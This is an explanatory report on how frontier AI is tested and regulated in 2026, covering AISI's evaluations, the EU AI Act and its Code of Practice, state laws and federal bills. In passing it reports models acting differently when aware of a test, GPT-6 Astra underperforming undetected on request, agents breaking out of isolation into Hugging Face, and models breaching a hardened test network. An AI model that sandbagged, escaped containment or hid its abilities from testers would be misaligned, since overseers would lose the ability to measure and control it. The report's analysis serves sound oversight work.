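Comparing models is probably more informative than any single rate. How often a model misbehaves in a simulation depends on how strongly the scenario encourages misbehavior, and the testers choose the scenario. Astra's apparent awareness of the simulation could also shift the result in either direction. A model may attack more freely if it treats the scenario as unreal, or behave better if it treats the scenario as a monitored test.

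AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model, so the finding could not have affected the release date. OpenAI does not appear to have changed Astra's safeguards in response. On the same day as AISI's publication, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the published accounts do not link that decision to AISI.

The July accident had a clearer effect on AISI itself, which began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. On 1 October, it described the changes to its test security and the work still to do. A government tester who removes a model's safeguards and connects it to the internet takes on some of the developer's responsibility for containing it.

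### A simulated company network, December

AISI also tests how well models can attack a network on their own. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build. A model starts with some access and must get through a series of obstacles to reach its goal. In the earlier ranges, including the one that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, the builders had left a weak path for the model to find.

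AISI next built Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberate way in. According to *The Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a route by itself in a company network whose security design had been reviewed. The work took five months. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

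| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*Results on Zero Energy, as reported by Constantin.*

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

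The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concluded that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. A security team might also notice an intruder at work for 15 hours, and the 23 successful runs were all on one network. But these advantages do not easily explain the jump between generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and failed every time.

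OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, within about a week of the end of AISI's tests, and rated its cyber capability Critical. AISI published its report on 1 December, after the release, and said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the tests changed the release date or the safeguards.

It did lead the NCSC to urge other organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). That is useful advice if models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards are likely to follow within months. AISI also needs a harder test, because its best range can no longer show where the strongest models fail, though it can still show that one model is faster or cheaper than another.

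### Is voluntary testing enough?

Voluntary testing has been quick to set up. CAISI signed its agreements without waiting for Congress, and the agencies produced the federal framework within 60 days. Developers have also voluntarily given testers things that might be hard to specify in a law, such as unfinished models, versions without safeguards and their internal monitors. A company that expected a penalty for every bad result might hand over only what the law required.

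This kind of trust can survive criticism. Six weeks after AISI published its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra, it was testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. This suggests that testers don't have to stay quiet to keep their access, though one case isn't enough to establish how a developer would react to a finding that threatened a major launch.

The main objection is that developers can refuse testing, as Meta did for months in the American system, or cooperate and then ignore the result. The agreements can also change with politics, as they did when the administration renegotiated the ones from 2024. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

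In the United States, "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies to take part. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies do so because they want to be in the government's "good graces". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes a similar view of the June order, describing it as voluntary in form but as building significant institutions for reviewing models. After the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a developer would have good reason to expect consequences for refusing. This makes refusal less likely, but nobody has published the terms of the threat, so a smaller company that was not at the White House in August can hardly know what officials expect of it. AISI has no comparable threat behind it and depends more on goodwill.

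Several bills in Congress would make some testing mandatory, so developers could not refuse it. They could also guarantee testers a certain amount of time. But a mandate alone would not settle what result should stop a release. Zero Energy measured what the Astra models could do without their safeguards, and OpenAI and AISI agreed on that question. Whether it was safe to sell the model depended on how well the safeguards worked, which the test was not designed to measure.

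## How does the European Union supervise frontier developers?

The European Union supervises frontier developers under the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets their duties but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers still decide when to release a model, but most of the leading ones have agreed to send their reasons to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand changes, take a model off the market or impose a fine. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

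### Which models the Act covers

The Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The systemic-risk category is the Act's closest equivalent to "frontier". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

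A model enters the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the law presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. This partly addresses the concern Toner and Fist raised in 2023 about developers evading a limit on computing power by staying just under it. If a company stopped training just short of 10²⁵ operations, the Commission could still designate its model if it was capable enough.

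### What the Act requires

The Act calls the developer a "provider". *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

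Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model from digital and physical attacks. The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

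General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act (European Commission, 2025). This makes little difference at the frontier, since no model released in 2026 qualifies for the later date.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice gives more detail, and companies helped shape it but did not have the final word. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, as the drafters recount in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The work took nine months. It involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the safety and security groups. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, the lead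 author of the 2023 white paper that had proposed this kind of joint drafting.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models.

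Companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET describes a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. However, Article 53 reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards.

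The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently.

A company that has not signed the code has the same legal duties as one that has. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta, for instance, could submit its own risk assessments and test results for a systemic-risk model, but it would have to persuade officials that its whole method was good enough. xAI must show alternative means of compliance for transparency and copyright.

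### One model, step by step

Suppose an American company that has signed the code plans to launch a model in Europe on 1 June 2027. It expects training to pass 10²⁵ operations, so it notifies the Commission on 1 February.

The company next needs an approved safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires this within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the launch, so the company has until 1 March. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

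The framework must cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. Some developers' own policies omit some of these risks. Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for manipulation. Both companies signed the code, so the frameworks they give the AI Office need tiers for both risks. These frameworks can be separate from the companies' own policies.

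During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before launch, it must complete a full assessment. Its testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

Independent evaluators must also test the model. Under the code, the company should give them enough computing power and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the evaluators should start by early May. By comparison, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. The company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

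The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, after adding a safety margin. If it decides the risk is not acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until better safeguards reduce the risk. The company still has considerable discretion, because it also writes the criteria for "acceptable". Anthropic removed a similar commitment from its own policy in February 2026, but it has still made this one as a signatory.

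The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by launch day, 1 June. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June, as long as it submits an interim version first.

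The company does not have to wait for a reply, so it can start selling the model before anyone at the AI Office has read the report. A model that never goes on sale needs no Model Report, even if staff use it internally for months. The company's framework still covers that use. The public may see only a summary, because the code requires publication only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

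After launch, the company has to monitor the model and give outside evaluators free access to it. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. If the model is among its most capable, the company has to update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. A serious incident or a significant new ability can require an earlier update.

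### When something goes wrong

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
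| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

*Deadlines in the Code of Practice, from Samwald and colleagues.*

If the company in the example learned on 5 July that its model had broken into another firm's servers, it would have until 10 July to report the breach. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company cannot wait for proof that its model was the cause, because a reasonably likely link is enough to start the five-day period. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, with an analysis of the root cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution.

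Signatories to the code have committed to these deadlines. The Act itself requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the code has more room to argue about timing.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2025, the AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough.

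The first formal step is usually a request for information. By October 2026 the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

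The AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under *Article 92* (European Commission edition) if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and any level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot monitor the evaluators. AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for this kind of access.

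*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to add safeguards if the Commission's evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern. The developer can offer its own remedy instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. A recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model.

The August regulation also allows interim measures before the Commission opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market. This is the closest Europe has to a power to stop a release in advance, but it is only for emergencies, and most launches will involve no Commission decision. Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer might challenge such a measure in court.

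*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. Breaking the code is not listed as grounds for a fine, whereas California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework. The Commission must still take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

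A developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The main delay was to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that these rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The main duties for general-purpose models stayed generally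 unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

For frontier developers, the bigger change was who supervises their products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI, for instance, would answer to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT, rather than to national authorities for ChatGPT. The office also now supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. This should make supervision more consistent across the EU, but it gives the office more work.

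### Is the code flexible enough?

The main argument for the code is that much of its technical detail would soon have gone out of date if legislators had written it into the Act. The code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, gives examples and lets developers use alternatives that work at least as well. Developers have to reassess their frameworks at least once a year.

The code has remained relevant so far. In July 2025 it described the risk that a model might detect a test and deliberately underperform. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to. The code also called for developers to confine models to isolated environments, but this did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face a year later.

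Flexibility also makes a breach harder to prove. The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary", and a developer can usually argue that its measures were both. To fine a company for weak testing, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act intentionally or negligently, at a time when the standard was still changing. No court has yet ruled on how much of the code's language would hold up in such a dispute.

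### Did industry write its own rules?

The text of the code partly supports the objection that industry shaped it. Its basic format of risk tiers, safeguards and a release decision resembles the safety frameworks companies had already developed. The code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of systemic-risk models accept as best. It often requires the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but developers employ many of the people who know what the state of the art is.

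The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final version has ten. This is weak evidence that the drafters gave in to pressure, because they may have merged overlapping commitments instead. The third draft also contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final code. Measurable targets would have made it easier to tell whether a company was keeping its promises.

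Companies seem unlikely to have asked for other parts of the code. Developers must hand over unredacted reports, let outsiders test models that have few safeguards, and tolerate the publication of unwelcome findings. Meta did not sign, which suggests that at least one large developer found the terms unattractive. xAI accepted the safety chapter but not the other two, so safety was apparently not its main objection. Industry probably had considerable influence over the form of the rules, and its greatest remaining advantage is that each company is the first to judge its own risk.

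### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The Commission wrote that the AI Office had established the "structures and competencies" it needed before August 2026, but gave no staff figure. The office's workload is easier to estimate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart, and under the code each launch in Europe would call for a new or updated report with detailed test results. Other developers send reports too, and someone has to check whether the tests were adequate. Since July the office has also had to supervise many of the products built on these models.

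The Commission can hire independent experts to carry out evaluations, which would relieve some of the pressure on its AI Office. It has to consider whether the experts had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people with the most relevant experience. Without those people, the office would be more exposed to regulatory capture.

If the office were short of staff, more models would stay in use based on reports that no official had examined closely. The shortage would not delay launches, because developers do not need the office's approval.

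## What do American laws require, and what would new federal law change?

The only binding safety rules specifically for frontier developers in the United States are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and both carry penalties, but neither lets the state stop a release. The main federal proposals of 2026 would add outside audits and, in some versions, a way to halt a dangerous model, but they would also override much of the state law. Congress had not passed any of them by early December.

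### What California requires

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. SB 53, a less strict bill he signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The AI bills he signed in 2026 do not require a kill switch, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or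 cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
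- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The law also protects whistleblowers. If an employee who works on serious safety risks reports a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections could matter a lot, because employees are often the only people outside senior management who know whether a company is following its framework.

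### How New York differs

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final version drops the prohibition and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely follows California's law in many respects.

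| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Publication | Framework, plus a report on each new model | Same, but the framework must describe measures "in detail" |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services |
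| Imminent risk to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific protection |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

*The two state laws compared.*

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White single out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. New York's new office may prove to be a bigger departure. It can write rules, and large developers must register with it and pay for its work. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it can also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own incident reports. California's emergency office receives reports but has no comparable power to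 fill in the law's details.

The penalties are small for large developers. A single maximum fine in California is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. A lawsuit would probably harm the company more through publicity and disclosed documents than through fines.

### Punishing companies under their own rules

Both states let the developer decide most of what goes into its framework, including which tests are good enough and how much risk is too much. The developer writes and publishes the framework, and the state can then penalise the company for breaking it or misdescribing its compliance.

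Under this arrangement, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. If a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then launches a model after only one team has reported, the attorney general has a clear case. The vaguer promises that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks would give the state almost nothing to enforce. New York's requirement for detail may help, but a company could still comply by describing weak safeguards in detail.

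Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gave California no obvious ground to penalise Anthropic for its decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

The arrangement still improves on voluntary commitments. A company that promises something in its framework can no longer quietly ignore the promise when a launch date approaches. The state also needs far fewer specialists than it would if it approved the tests itself, and developers can replace an outdated test without waiting for new legislation. Courts have had little time to interpret the law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but the case is only weeks old.

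### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, on 2 June. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

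The draft covered subjects from cybersecurity to the workforce. On 23 July its two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. By October it was the leading frontier safety bill before Congress. That month Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
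|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | CAISI tests the most capable models before release | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers at least every six months | Private evaluators periodically assess developers and their models |
| Power to stop a model | None; CAISI recommends safeguards | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
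| Who approves auditors | CAISI certifies technical assessors | Commerce Department licenses verifiers | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves |
| State law | Overrides laws on the same frontier safety risks | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar laws; also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

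*How the three proposals divide the work.*

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing another bill. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* said in September that it was the only option with a chance of passing before 2027. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

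### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the state laws, each developer would write and publish its own framework. But a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a vague document and following it.

The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

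- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a framework, register with the Under Secretary and pay for an independent audit every year. This tier covers companies that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
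- A very large developer must also hire a licensed verifier. The thresholds for this tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

These tiers would cover some companies that the state laws do not. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years but earned only $60 million would count as large under the bill, even though its revenue would be far below the California and New York threshold of $500 million a year.

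The annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither state law contains such a standard. The standard would be difficult to apply because there is no agreed way to weigh, for instance, faster drug research against a small chance of a biological attack.

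The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require developers to report more incidents. Under the bill, they would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone was hurt. A developer that discovered the theft of its weights would have 72 hours to report it. Under the state laws, the developer might not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

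Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue. If the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violations, however, the state's case would have to wait, even if it was stronger than the federal one. It could resume if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

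The Under Secretary may raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such a model based on its capabilities.

### A compulsory test without a veto

Of the three proposals, only OpenAI's blueprint would require a government test before release. Testing would start once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

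Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that such a test is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to run it. Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days to test a model, and it has enough experts to examine one model thoroughly in that time. If three companies submit models in the same week, CAISI can either rush all three tests or finish one and skip the other two. The government would then know least when competition is most intense, which is also when companies have the strongest reasons to hurry.

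Khan suggested that a missed deadline trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission, or that CAISI get enough funding to keep up. Khan said the June draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thought the main constraint would be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, rather than buying computing power.

The lack of a veto was a separate problem. Publishing a bad result might embarrass a company, and courts could make it pay for harm afterwards, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Khan did see value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its customers.

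Even so, OpenAI's blueprint would improve on current practice. AISI published its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra only after the model's release. Under the blueprint, an equivalent CAISI finding would come before release if CAISI met its deadline, and the company would have to respond to it publicly.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for up to 90 days, which could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

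A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. If it found inadequate safeguards but no imminent danger, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to respond. The bill lists penalties for failing to respond but not for rejecting the recommendations, so the developer would still decide most disagreements about safeguards, although later rules on corrective action could change this.

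Anthropic's draft also uses the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

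The government's export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June gave the company a reason to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry differently, by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls if they gave another reason. The FRONTIER Act is the better design for a real emergency because the secretary can act first and defend the decision afterwards.

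Critics also objected to how the Anthropic draft treats evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later. Hashim did say that its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

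*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said Anthropic's draft bill did not include everything the company would like to see passed. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Should federal law override state law?

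Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The department announced a task force to do this the next month. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs either to win in court or to have Congress preempt the laws.

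Supporters of preemption want to avoid fifty sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued that a single national standard would protect the public and give developers clear rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers generally sell the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for everyone. OpenAI made a similar argument for what it called "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the ones the states agree on.

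The patchwork of state laws is still mostly a prediction. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. But the differences may grow. Illinois legislators have passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, and IAPP saw that requirement as a model for the audits in the June draft.

Opponents fear that a weak federal law would erase the only binding rules without replacing them. The June draft gave them grounds for concern because it would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Roll Call, 2026). These included a California law that has little to do with catastrophic risk and makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet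 proposed but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

This objection applies only partly to the FRONTIER Act. The bill would preempt state law only on audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, so California's training-data law would probably survive. California's whistleblower protections for employees would probably survive too, because the bill has no section on whistleblowers. On most of the subjects it preempts, the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. But states could no longer set stricter rules than Congress on those subjects, even if the federal rules proved too weak.

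The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. Verifiers could not get licences until the Under Secretary had written the rules, probably in late August 2027, and the largest developers would then have another year to hire a verifier. If the Act preempted state laws immediately, companies could go a year without any legal duty to publish a framework. Khan identified this risk in OpenAI's blueprint and warned against cancelling working state laws before the federal system could function. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

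Anthropic argued in June that Congress should leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Anthropic's October draft would have overridden those rules and prevented the Commerce Department from ever defining what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, replied that a federal regime replacing many state laws should at least be able to evolve.

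### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It added that AI did not seem to have decided many races. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups favouring safety rules did well.

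The bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties. Democrats will now decide which bills reach a vote, and they may want stronger rules than Obernolte and Trahan could agree on in July, before the summer's incidents made AI safety a prominent issue.

President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. He wants Congress to override state AI laws, so Democrats can offer to support that in exchange for stricter federal duties. Democrats can also wait longer than the industry can, because without a federal law, New York's act takes effect on 1 January and other states remain free to pass tougher laws.

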